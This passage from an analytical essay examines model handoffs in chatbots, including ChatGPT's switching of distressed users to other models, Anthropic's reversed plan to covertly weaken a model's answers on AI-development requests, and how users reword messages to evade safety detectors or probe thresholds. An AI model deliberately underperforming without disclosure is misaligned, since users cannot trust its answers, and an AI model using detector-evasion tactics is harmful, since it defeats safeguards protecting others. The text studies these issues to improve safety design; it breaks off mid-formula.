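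In a 28 September statement that Willison reproduced, Nick Turley of OpenAI said that "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked." This helps only users who already suspect a switch. Because the system switched message by message, the model that answered the question might not be the one that wrote the reply that made the user suspicious.

The Decoder reported that some critics found the practice patronising and thought it blurred the line between protecting children and restricting everyone. Lex pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised less than two weeks earlier to "treat our adult users like adults".

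### The hidden limits in Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it notified users of cybersecurity and biology handoffs. But a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card described another safeguard, which users would not see. It applied to requests for help developing advanced language models, such as help building the infrastructure to train them.

According to a passage thezvi quotes, Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 less effective at these requests by changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations or retraining a small part of it. Fable 5 itself would still answer, so this wasn't a handoff. A user could mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model could produce.

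Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The rate within those organisations could be much higher. If they sent 1% of all traffic, about 3% of their requests would have been affected. If they also got poor answers to 5% of their other requests, the hidden limits would account for more than a third of their poor answers, and they could not have told which ones. For an average customer the share would be only 0.6%, but customers had no way of knowing whether they were average.

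*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes the backlash that began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic's "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopoly. Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for advanced AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

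Anthropic apologised the next day and said that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It replaced the hidden limits with a visible handoff to Opus 4.8 and promised that its API would give a reason for each refusal. Anthropic's explanation is reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). The company said that hidden safeguards are harder to probe and can be narrower, which had let it release the model quickly with very few false alarms. It said a visible safeguard would cause more false alarms while it improved its classifiers, but didn't estimate how many more.

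The restriction remained. Anthropic told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*) that it wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to catch up with the United States, for instance by optimising their own chips.

thezvi argues that the visible version is less disruptive even if it intervenes ten times as often. A hidden limit on 0.03% of requests can make far more people suspicious whenever an answer looks odd, while a visible handoff affects only the people who get one, and they still get an answer from a good model. This seems right for a product that people use for research, where someone who doesn't know about the limit may abandon a good idea because of a deliberately poor answer.

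### What users said when GPT-4o and Replika changed

Two large studies have examined the protests over GPT-4o through posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts during nine days in August 2025, and two researchers coded them by hand. About 27% of the posts expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it as a tool, for instance at work. Some posts did both.

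Lai also scored how strongly each post described a loss of choice. Claims about users' rights appeared in 52% of posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed" and in 15% of posts with milder language or none. Expressions of grief were about equally common in both groups. This suggests that losing a choice and losing a companion provoke separate complaints. But only 31 posts used the strongest language, and people who think in terms of rights may be more likely to write "forced".

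*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, which includes the September switches. Wu used a language model to sort the posts and found that 27,560 made at least one specific demand. The table shows five of the most common demands, and a post could make more than one.

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
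| The company should disclose, explain and answer for its changes | 46% |
| Restore or keep GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop or reverse routing, safety mechanisms and similar interventions | 21% |
| Give users more control over which model they use | 20% |
| Stop portraying users as addicted, delusional or fake | 13% |

Demands for openness were slightly more common than demands for the model itself. Wu hasn't yet checked the coding of these demands against human judgement, so small differences may mean little.

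Both studies measure complaints from people who joined a protest. They can't show how most users felt, whether anyone's health suffered, or whether the complaints were accurate. Many protesters called GPT-4o's successors "cold" or "robotic". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) set out to test such claims and reports no known published study that had already done so.

Research on Replika, an AI companion app, comes closer to measuring harm. In February 2023, an Italian regulator ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company then removed erotic roleplay for users worldwide without warning them, and companions that had returned users' advances began changing the subject.

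De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compared 12,793 posts in Replika forums on Reddit from before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. The share of posts with terms linked to mental health problems, such as "I want to die", rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. The team found no similar rise in negative posts in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update. These are counts of words in public posts, and the 0.65% represents only 63 posts. They suggest that the change distressed some users, but don't show how many or for how long.

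De Freitas and colleagues then ran an experiment with 320 users of AI companions. Participants imagined that an update had left their companion either unchanged or cold towards them. Some also read that they could return to the old version. Participants then rated how much they would mourn the original companion, from 0 to 100.

| | No way back | Could return to the old version |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
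| Companion turned cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

When an AI companion had turned cold, offering users a way back reduced their mourning, but they still mourned much more than if the companion hadn't changed. If it hadn't changed, the offer made them mourn more, perhaps because it led them to suspect a hidden difference. Telling users about a switch caused by a false alarm could have a similar effect, especially if the more cautious model gives almost the same answer as the original model would have.

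In another experiment, 302 users imagined an update that only improved their companion's grasp of language. Mourning still rose from 13.9 to 21.4, so users may also feel a loss when the model that takes over is better. Both experiments measured reactions to imagined changes, and people may respond differently to a real one.

### When a patient's therapist changes

*What happens when the therapist leaves?* (Zimmermann, Reiser and colleagues, 2019) followed patients who moved to a new therapist during cognitive behavioural therapy. After each session, patients reported their symptoms, and both patients and therapists rated their working relationship. The relationship ratings dropped after the transfer. They returned to their earlier level after about three sessions on average for patients and about five for therapists, and symptoms didn't get worse.

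This is reassuring, but Zimmermann (2019) notes in *An understudied species* that all 124 patients had agreed to the transfer. A chatbot user may get no warning and can leave at once.

Steuwe, Berg and colleagues (2017) studied a more vulnerable group in *Impact of therapist change after initial contact and traumatic burden on dropout*. Their 89 hospital patients had features of borderline personality disorder, which often involves an intense fear of abandonment. Each patient had a one-hour briefing with a therapist and started treatment two or three months later. For organisational reasons, 47 of them then got a different therapist, and 40% of those 47 left treatment early, compared with 7% of the patients who kept the same therapist.

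The difference is large, especially after a single meeting, but the change of therapist may not have caused all of it. The hospital didn't assign therapists at random, no patient gave the change as a reason for leaving, and staff had discharged half of the patients who left early, mostly for breaking rules. A follow-up study, *Therapeutic alliance and dropout in patients with borderline pathology*, found no significant link between a change of therapist and a weaker relationship with the new one. Steuwe and colleagues mention that staff had told patients a change was likely, so a general warning may not be enough.

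The two studies suggest that most patients adjust to a new therapist but that some vulnerable ones may leave. So the average reaction to a handoff could hide serious harm to a few of the people the handoff is meant to protect.

### Why a switch costs trust

Telling users about the switch can't prevent all of the damage, because the receiving model may sound different or give a worse answer. Among the posts in Wu's study that demanded an end to routing and similar interventions, 39% argued that the replacement was inadequate, 30% cited the way the old model interacted or the quality of its replies, and only 15% cited users' rights. The company can train the receiving model to keep the tone of the conversation in distress handoffs, but it has to accept some loss of quality when the handoff is for containment.

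Users may also feel judged. Lex objected that OpenAI, by citing "acute distress" as the reason for the switches, was treating everyone it rerouted as a possible crisis case. That complaint will often be fair, since about 19 in 20 flags were wrong in the earlier example of a detector for suicidal thoughts.

The Fable 5 episode suggests that hiding a restriction adds to the backlash against it. Anthropic's visible handoffs in cybersecurity and biology affected up to 5% of sessions, probably far more than its hidden limits did, yet Goldman reports that the early backlash centred on the hidden limits. Concealment may not be the only reason, because those limits also affected AI researchers, who were unusually well placed to notice and publicise them. When Anthropic made the limits visible, Willison welcomed the notice but would have preferred the company to drop the restriction altogether.

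None of these studies compared a disclosed switch with a hidden one, so they can't show how much trust a notice preserves. That probably depends on how well the receiving model responds. Users may forgive a hidden switch that gives them a better answer more easily than an announced one that leads to a lecture.

Losing trust can itself endanger a user in distress. Someone who mentions suicide and gets a colder reply may leave, or may stay but stop mentioning it, which gives both the detector and the model less information. A small improvement in the answers isn't worth much if the switch drives many people away. In an earlier example, a handoff averted 42 units of harm in a conversation about suicide and 195 in one about delusions. Suppose that a user who leaves because of the switch gets none of that benefit and also loses 100 units of support. The handoff then does more harm than good if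 more than about 30% of the users at risk of suicide leave, or more than about 66% of those with delusions. The 100 is only a guess, and leaving might help someone whose chatbot had been endorsing a delusion.

### Ways of telling the user

The right notice depends on whether the handoff is meant to help the user or to keep know-how from them.

| Design | User in distress | Flagged biology or hacking request |
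|---|---|---|
| No notice | Alarms nobody until users find out | The user may rely on a weaker answer without knowing it |
| Label with the model's name | Honest, but the user has to guess why the model changed | Shows which model to credit or blame |
| Label with a reason | Can sound like a diagnosis, and usually a wrong one | Lets a legitimate user rephrase or appeal, but also informs an attacker |
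| Asking first | Gives the user control, but delays help and allows a refusal | Safe, because refusing doesn't bring back the primary model |
| Off switch | Respects choice, but people at high risk may use it | Can stop the automatic switch but not the block |

In containment, a label that gives a broad reason for the switch seems best, because it lets a biologist judge how far to trust the answer and report a mistake. Anthropic's apps come close to this. Anthropic can also safely let users turn off automatic switching, because neither editing a flagged request nor sending it to the weaker model gives them the primary model's answer to the original request.

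Asking first is riskier in a crisis, because a user who says no stays with the model the company trusts less. Asking also gives someone who may be barely coping a decision to make about software. For milder topics, such as loneliness or a break-up, there is time to ask, and a user who agrees to the switch may accept the new model more readily. The patients in Zimmermann and colleagues' study had agreed to their transfer, though the study didn't test whether agreeing helped.

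A distress notice also has to suit the many people who get one by mistake. A sentence such as "You may be in crisis" would offend or worry most of them. The notice could instead describe the subject: "A different model is answering because this conversation touches on a sensitive topic." This wording is true in nearly every case and includes no guess about the user's state of mind.

The receiving model can do part of this work in its reply. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy advises therapists who take over a client that the client may have felt abandoned when they lost their previous therapist. A receiving model could briefly acknowledge the change, show that it has read the conversation, and continue with what the user was saying. If it replies with only a list of helpline numbers, the user may well feel that the chatbot has passed them on to get rid of them.

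Switching models without notice may also carry legal risk. Lex argues that OpenAI delivered a different product from the one the user had selected, which could count as a deceptive practice under laws such as the Australian Consumer Law, but cites no ruling that supports this. OpenAI could reply that it announced the plan on 2 September, but Lex says the switches went far beyond the acute distress described in that announcement. Notifying users at each switch would remove most of the basis for this complaint.

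### Adult choice and protection in a crisis

The argument for letting users choose the model is that adults have information about their own lives that a classifier lacks, and many have paid for access to a particular model. One protester quoted by Lai wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Someone may have good reasons to prefer a familiar model, such as having been helped by it before. On this view, the company may recommend a more cautious model but shouldn't impose it.

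Defenders of handoffs can reply that the model a user chose may be part of the problem. GPT-4o often reinforced delusions or mania in Transluce's simulations, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made the model flatter users too much. A person whose chatbot agrees with a delusion will probably want to keep that chatbot. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional closeness can lead users to oppose its removal. But this reply applies to only a small share of the people affected, because most flags are false alarms.

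The argument for protection is strongest when someone's life is in danger. OpenAI planned its routing after growing criticism over mental health emergencies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will add new safety features to ChatGPT after criticism*. A user planning suicide is unlikely to open a menu and pick a safer model. If the company knows the selected model handles such conversations badly, it bears some responsibility for leaving the user with it.

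Critics can answer that a handoff protects people only if the receiving model is better and the user stays to talk to it. In September 2025, OpenAI's reasoning model only partly met the first condition because it still handled delusions poorly. Nobody has published evidence on whether users stay. Protection also doesn't require secrecy, because a company can override a user's choice of model and tell the user it has done so.

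When a company decides which emotional conversations to hand off, it can count the loss of choice as part of the harm a handoff does to a user who didn't need it. In the earlier example, a needed handoff averts 200 units of harm. If overriding the user's choice raises the loss on a harmless conversation from 1 unit to 10, the threshold for a handoff rises from about 1% to 11/210, or about 5.2%. The company would still hand off a conversation about a suicide plan, but it would have little reason to switch models because a user called a reply amazing.

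The user's choice matters less in containment, where other people would bear the harm. Anthropic doesn't need a biologist's consent to withhold its most capable model from a dangerous request. But it should tell the biologist which model answered, because otherwise the biologist may plan an experiment around a weaker model's mistake.

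## Users who work around the handoff or seek it out

If a company picks the model for its users, some will change what they write to get the model they want. A threshold that works well at launch may work worse as users learn what triggers a switch.

### Who gains from avoiding or triggering a handoff

In containment, users have good reason to avoid the weaker receiving model. Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research because so many questions in that field lead to a handoff.

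When a user is distressed, their impression of the receiving model may matter more than how good it is. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* compared GPT-4o with two newer OpenAI models in 14 emotionally difficult conversations. Across 2,100 replies, it found no change in empathy, which GPT-4o's users said they missed. People still have a reason to avoid a model that seems cold to them, even if it is just as empathetic.

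The company should have different goals for different people who try to avoid a handoff. It wants to stop misusers, who are looking for know-how to harm others. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems and find weaknesses, may want the same know-how, and the company would like to provide it. Distressed people may hide their distress to keep talking to a familiar model, and the company wants them to speak openly.

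Other users may want the handoff. If the receiving model is better or normally costs extra, someone could exaggerate their distress to get it. This was probably rare in ChatGPT, because a hard question would have worked as well as a feigned crisis. OpenAI said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that it already sent conversations needing extra thought to reasoning models. In containment, an honest user gains nothing by triggering a switch to a model they can already choose from the menu, but an attacker might trigger one to learn where the threshold lies or because the receiving model is easier to mislead.

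### What happens around a known threshold

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies classifiers that people try to game. In one example, the number of books in a child's home predicts success at school. If schools used this to choose pupils, parents could buy books and leave them unread in the attic. The paper treats the problem as a game in which one player publishes a classifier and the other can then change their input. The second player does so only if the better outcome is worth more than the money or effort the change takes, and changes no more than necessary.

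Suppose a detector scores users from 0 to 100, a score above 60 triggers the handoff, and each unit of effort spent on rewording lowers the score by one point. Keeping the primary model is worth 20 units of effort to a misuser and 5 to a harmless user. Misusers who score up to 80 will then reword, but harmless users will do so only if they score 65 or less.

| Original score | Harmless users | Misusers |
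|---|---|---|
| 40 to 45 | 2,000 | 10 |
| 45 to 60 | 3,000 | 30 |
| 60 to 65 | 200 | 10 |
| 65 to 80 | 300 | 30 |
| Above 80 | 20 | 20 |

The next table shows what happens if the company keeps this threshold or lowers it to 40 to make up for the rewording.

| | Harmless users handed off | Harmless users who reword | Misusers handed off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 60, nobody rewords | 520 | 0 | 60 |
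| Threshold 60, users reword | 320 | 200 | 20 |
| Threshold 40, users reword | 3,520 | 2,000 | 60 |

With the threshold at 60, rewording lets 40 misusers stay on the primary model. They end up just below the threshold, alongside 200 harmless users who also reworded. One in six people in this group is a misuser, compared with about one in 100 of those who scored 45 to 60 from the start. A detector calibrated on older conversations will therefore understate the risk just below a known threshold, which makes audits there more useful.

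Lowering the threshold to 40 brings the number of misusers caught back to 60, but it also hands off 11 times as many harmless users. All 3,000 harmless users who originally scored 45 to 60 lose the primary model, while the 30 misusers with the same scores reword their messages and keep it. The stricter rule burdens harmless users more than misusers because harmless users are less willing to work around it.

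*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) proves a general version of this trade-off for institutions that accept or reject people, such as lenders. It defines the social burden as the average effort that deserving people would need to make to be accepted. When an institution starts from the threshold that would be best if nobody gamed the system, any change that makes its decisions more accurate despite gaming also raises the social burden. The proof assumes that looking more deserving always takes more effort.

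The burden can also fall hardest on disadvantaged groups, and a stricter rule can widen the gap between them and other groups. With handoffs, this might affect people writing in a second language, who may find it harder to rephrase a harmless question. Milli and colleagues suggest considering thresholds between the two extremes, which are 40 and 60 in the example.

Keeping the threshold secret offers limited protection because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, details can leak and outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions. They suggest relying more on features that are hard to change, such as the link in a message meant to spread malware, since the message is useless without it. They tested this approach on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and they had partly misjudged how hard it was for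 spammers to change each feature.

However, finding the best rule can be very hard. Hardt and colleagues gave an efficient method for costs with a simple structure, but showed that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal, no efficient method can always find even a locally optimal rule, which is one that no small change would improve.

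The spam example is encouraging for containment. Someone who wants dangerous know-how needs it to appear in the answer, so a detector that reads answers checks for something they can't easily do without. Testers have bypassed safeguards of this kind, and companies have then strengthened them. But a distressed user can stop mentioning despair with almost no effort and still have the conversation, so better detection is less likely to solve the problem for distress.

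### Patients who hide suicidal thoughts

Many patients already hide suicidal thoughts from the people treating them. Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues surveyed 6,770 adults in 12 countries who had experienced such thoughts (*Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians*, 2025). The share who had ever concealed them from a clinician ranged from 7.2% in Taiwan to 48.2% in the United States.

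Fear of the consequences is a common reason for hiding suicidal thoughts. *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2018) analysed written answers from 66 therapy clients who had concealed such thoughts. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalisation, which they expected even for mild thoughts. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if that threat became smaller or easier to control. Shame was a less common reason. In Peterkin and colleagues' larger survey, the most common type of reason, at 35.6%, was a negative inner experience, so milder consequences wouldn't persuade everyone to speak.

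*Non-disclosing youth* (McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional in the past year. Of these, 39% had not told the professional about the thoughts. The most common reason was doubt that the professional would keep it confidential, and 61 people said it was because nobody had asked. Two-thirds of all participants said they would be more likely to speak if they were sure of confidentiality, and 54% if the professional asked. Most participants were young women who had responded to Facebook advertisements, so the percentages may not hold for other groups.

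Some patients disclose only as much as they think is safe. In *I just held it to myself*, a study of people who had suicidal thoughts during pregnancy or after a birth, one participant told a therapist about the thoughts but not about being close to acting on them, explaining that "you don't want to tell them so much that they hospitalize you". Like the misusers who reword until they are just below the threshold, these patients hide the risk, but they are also the ones in danger.

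Clinicians interviewed for *They’ll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation* try to reduce military clients' fear of disclosure by explaining when they would recommend hospital, and that suicidal thoughts alone don't necessarily lead there. This may reassure clients who expected worse, but it also shows others what to leave out if they want to avoid hospital. Young adults in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* held back because they didn't know what would happen if they disclosed, which suggests that unclear rules can also keep people from speaking openly.

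Being switched to another model is much milder than being hospitalized, so fewer chatbot users should feel they need to hide what they're thinking. But OpenAI also alerts some parents and trusted contacts, and users may not know which remarks lead to which response. If a handoff alone doesn't notify anyone, a company could tell users that.

People may also be franker about suicidal thoughts with a device than with a person, which would give chatbots an advantage. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60% of people who had reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them by telephone less than 24 hours later, though in some cases the thoughts may have passed. A handoff that users dislike could make them less frank, which might do as much harm as driving them away.

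### Making avoidance harder

Users gain less from rewording one message when a detector judges the whole conversation. But an early message can then affect later, harmless requests. *The Violation State* (2026) examined 30 ChatGPT conversations in which earlier requests had triggered safeguards. In 13 of them, ChatGPT attributed its refusal of a harmless request, such as one for a modern kitchen, to the user's earlier requests. Models' explanations of their refusals aren't reliable, but an honest user in this position may have to abandon a long conversation.

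Earlier context does less harm if the model uses it only to inform its answer. When OpenAI tested its safety summaries in everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers written with and without them.

The company can also look at activity across the whole account. OpenAI does this when it temporarily suspends access for suspicious cybersecurity activity. If a customer gives each end user an identifier, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, everyone in the organisation may lose access because of one person. Customers can appeal if they need access back before the seven-day suspension ends.

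A limit on the number of flags would also penalise heavy users. Suppose a security team sends 200 harmless requests a week and the detector flags 3% of them, while a misuser sends 20 and the detector flags 20%. The team gets about six flags and the misuser about four, so a limit of five would usually suspend the wrong account. A limit on the share of requests flagged would work better here, although misuse could still go unnoticed among many ordinary requests from the same account.

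People who want to misuse a model also have a reason to steal trusted accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that some attempts at misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic. Monitoring normally requires storing conversations that customers may want to keep private. Anthropic plans to let businesses keep this data in cloud storage they control, which should reduce the loss of privacy but not eliminate it.

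Charging for blocked requests makes it more expensive to probe the detector. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before any answer appears. The charge applies to requests about biology, distillation and the development of advanced language models, where Anthropic's false alarm rates were lowest as of September 2026. It doesn't apply to cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage.

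Charging for blocked requests looks like a weak deterrent against anyone with money. At $3 per million tokens, the price cited earlier for one Claude model, an attacker would pay $60 for 10,000 blocked requests of 2,000 tokens each. A biologist whose 50,000-token conversation triggers one false alarm would pay 15 cents, 25 times the attacker's cost per request. An attacker using a stolen account would pay nothing. Charging distressed users for a handoff would be even harder to defend, because it would give them another reason to stay silent.

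### Verified access for professionals

A professional with a legitimate need shouldn't have to disguise it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from someone repairing software or someone attacking it, and that restrictions have made good-faith work harder. OpenAI therefore also considers who is asking. Each approval under its programme currently applies only to a specific person or service, a specific model and a specific product, and more specialised access needs a separate review.

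Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a similar scheme for professionals whose work is blocked by the company's ordinary safeguards. The table, based on *Cyber Verification Program*, shows the scheme's three levels.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
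| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; the US government takes part in the review |

In strategic classification terms, the programme asks for evidence that real professionals often already have and misusers would struggle to produce. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or credit for reporting a vulnerability. Anthropic also requires security measures such as multi-factor authentication, which make approved accounts harder to steal.

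Honest users bear much of the burden of verification too. Independent testers can't apply for Red Team Access, however skilled they are, and a new firm without recognised credentials may have to wait until it is a year old. Users on the free plan can't join. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data, and warns that its safeguards may still block some permitted work. It offers a separate programme for organisations that do life sciences research. Despite these drawbacks, verification seems better for professionals than a stricter detector, since it gives them a legitimate way to get the primary model's help.

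### Giving users less reason to avoid the switch

The company can also improve the receiving model, so that users lose less from a handoff. In the numerical example, suppose keeping the primary model is worth only 1 unit to harmless users instead of 5. If scores are spread evenly within each band, the total loss to harmless users at the threshold of 40, including the effort of rewording, falls from about 22,600 units to 5,300. More of them get a handoff because fewer reword their messages, but they lose much less from each one.

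Making the receiving model better to talk to can't remove a misuser's incentive to avoid the handoff, because that model has to lack the know-how the misuser wants. It is more promising for distress, because people have little reason to hide it from a model that keeps the tone of the conversation and responds well. But the company could make the model so agreeable that it no longer challenges a delusion, so it should test changes in tone for safety as well as popularity.

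If the receiving model becomes clearly better than the primary one, more people will want to trigger the handoff. The simplest solution is to let users select the receiving model directly. If it is too expensive to offer without limits, the company could give everyone a small allowance, so that nobody has to fake a crisis to use it.

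## Testing whether handoffs reduce harm

A handoff may prevent no harm even if its detector is accurate and hard to game. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, compared the severity of prompts and answers that people had labelled for self-harm, violence, hate and sexual content. The answer was less severe than the prompt in 61% of cases, equally severe in 36%, and more severe in 3%. Judging by the prompt alone would therefore often overestimate the harm a handoff could prevent.

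Chatbots can also notice distress without responding usefully. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help.

Medicine offers a starker example. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) describes a randomised trial with 18,882 outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts. Some continued with usual care, and the others were also offered either care management or online skills training. According to the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022), care management didn't reduce self-harm, and patients offered the skills training harmed themselves significantly more often than those in usual care. The health systems had found people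 at risk, but they needed the usual-care group to learn that the extra help they offered didn't work.

### The best single model as the baseline

A company should compare the whole handoff system with the best single model it could give everyone. Comparing it only with the primary model is too easy a test. Suppose the primary model causes 100 units of harm a month, counting both dangerous answers and needless refusals, and the handoff system causes 60. If the receiving model would cause only 50 when answering everyone, the company should use that model for everyone instead of the handoff system.

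How the company picks that single model can determine the result. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) studied this in *False Floors*, using published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests in seven categories. They counted an answer as harmful if either of two automated judges had rated it harmful. For each model, they trained a simple classifier to predict from a request's wording whether the model's answer would be harmful. A router then sent each request to the model with the lowest predicted harm. They tested the router in five rounds, each time on categories they had left out of its training.

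They compared the router with two baselines. The hindsight baseline is the single model that did best on the test requests in each round. The advance baseline is the single model that did best on the training requests. A company can use only the advance baseline, because it has to choose a model before it sees the answers.

| Models available | Harmful answers: hindsight baseline | Advance baseline | Router |
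|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

With all 44 models, the router's harm rate was 0.082 higher than the hindsight baseline's and 0.031 lower than the advance baseline's. Whether the router looks like a success therefore depends on the baseline. In every round, at least one model had given no harmful answers to the test requests, so no router could have beaten the hindsight baseline.

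However, the router's better result than the advance baseline isn't evidence that matching requests to models works. The router could combine its prediction for each request with each model's average predicted harm, and Bhatti and Vaddina tuned the mix on the training data. With 44 models, the tuning gave the individual predictions no weight, so the router sent every request in a round to one model. In three of the five rounds, that was the advance baseline's model. The router's whole advantage came from using a different model in the other two.

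### Requests unlike the training data

The router did much better on familiar kinds of request. When Bhatti and Vaddina split the requests at random, so that every category could appear in training, the router beat even the hindsight baseline by 0.015 to 0.036. Given one request that drew a harmful answer and one that didn't, its classifiers ranked the pair correctly about 86% of the time, compared with 65% for new categories.

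A company that tests its handoff on a random sample of past conversations may see a benefit that disappears when a new kind of risk appears. It should keep entire kinds of risk out of the training data, for example by training a detector on conversations about suicide and delusions and testing it on ones about eating disorders. It should also choose the single-model baseline before looking at the test results.

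Good ranking doesn't guarantee less harm. In a simulation, Bhatti and Vaddina held the share of correctly ranked pairs at 80% and changed only the spread of the scores. The router's harm rate went from 0.01 below the hindsight baseline to 0.05 above it. Choosing a baseline only for low harm could make the product worse, because the safest single model in the pool of 44 refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

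Research on ordinary accuracy also suggests that routers achieve much less than they could in theory. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, calculated that perfectly choosing among eight models for each question would beat the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 percentage points. The strongest practical router they tested achieved 7.5% to 14.4% of that gain.

The size of the effect in *False Floors* is less certain than its direction. With 44 models, the hindsight baseline's advantage over the advance baseline fell from 0.113 to 0.012 when only one of the two judges was counted. Of the seven safety data sets the study examined, only this one showed a large effect of new categories, and much of that effect came from its 100 requests about copyright.

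The study also provides little evidence about distress that develops over many messages. Its chat data consisted mostly of single requests in English, and the router chose a model once, before any model had answered. A distress handoff can wait for later messages, which might make it work better than this router, but the receiving model may then take over a conversation that has already gone wrong. Bhatti and Vaddina treat switching partway through a task as a separate question, which they can't answer with their data.

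### From replay to a silent detector

The company should first test a handoff by replaying past conversations. It gives both models the same history up to the point where the detector would have intervened, and experts grade the two answers without knowing which model wrote which. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) shows that when both decision-makers' answers are available for the cases handed off, the average difference between them is the effect of handing those cases off.

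An overall score would hide most of this effect. If the system hands off 1% of conversations and improves the answers in them by 30 percentage points, the overall score rises by only 0.3 points. Palomba and colleagues used five data sets to test systems that deferred to people, and deferring brought no clear benefit on the one that involved classifying galaxies. On chest X-rays, it clearly improved accuracy for men but not for women, so a company should check results separately for different groups of users.

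Replaying a logged conversation can test a new model's next answer but not what follows, because the user's later messages were replies to the old model. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured this problem in programming agents. The study copied a task partway through, then let a different model continue one copy and the original model continue another. After an early switch, the next action differed from the original run in about three-quarters of cases, compared with 6% to 35% when the same model continued. Predictions based on old logs were wrong in all five cases where either the prediction or the real result was a success. Five cases are very few, but a chat user's replies probably depend on the model's previous answer at least as much as a computer's output depends on an agent's previous action.

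A simulated user can continue the conversation with each model, and running the original model twice shows how much the results vary by chance. But *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) warns that simulated users tend to be too cooperative and too similar to one another, which makes models look more competent than they are. A real person in distress may leave, lie or get angry. Replay and simulation can rule out a bad receiving model, but they can't show that a good one helps people.

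The next step is to run the detector on live conversations without letting it switch models. This shows the company how many conversations the detector would hand off, whether its risk scores match how often conversations are actually risky, and how often users leave or seek help without a handoff. The company can also check for risky conversations the detector missed. All existing safeguards should stay on, and a reviewer who finds someone in immediate danger should act. If a handoff system is already running, the company should test a new detector silently alongside the old one instead of turning protection off.

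### Randomising where either model might be better

It hardly matters which model answers conversations close to the threshold, so the company can assign those at random. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls this a tie-breaking design and cites its early use in a programme for unemployed people at risk of staying out of work long-term. With a threshold of 1%, a company might hand off every conversation above 2% and none below 0.5%, and randomise those in between.

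The company should randomise users instead of messages, so that nobody moves back and forth between models. It should also analyse users in their original groups even if they switch back or leave, because excluding those who left would hide one of the main ways a handoff can fail.

But about 99 in 100 conversations in that band are harmless, so the trial will measure the annoyance of unnecessary handoffs quite well. It will reveal little about how much harm handoffs prevent in real crises. To learn about real crises, the company could randomise high-risk users between two cautious models when it doesn't know which is better. Users who show signs of both self-harm and delusions would be candidates, since each version of GPT-5.2 did better on one of the two.

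Rare harms also require enormous trials. Suppose that serious self-harm follows 1 in 10,000 conversations with the primary model, and that a handoff halves this. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two rates. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

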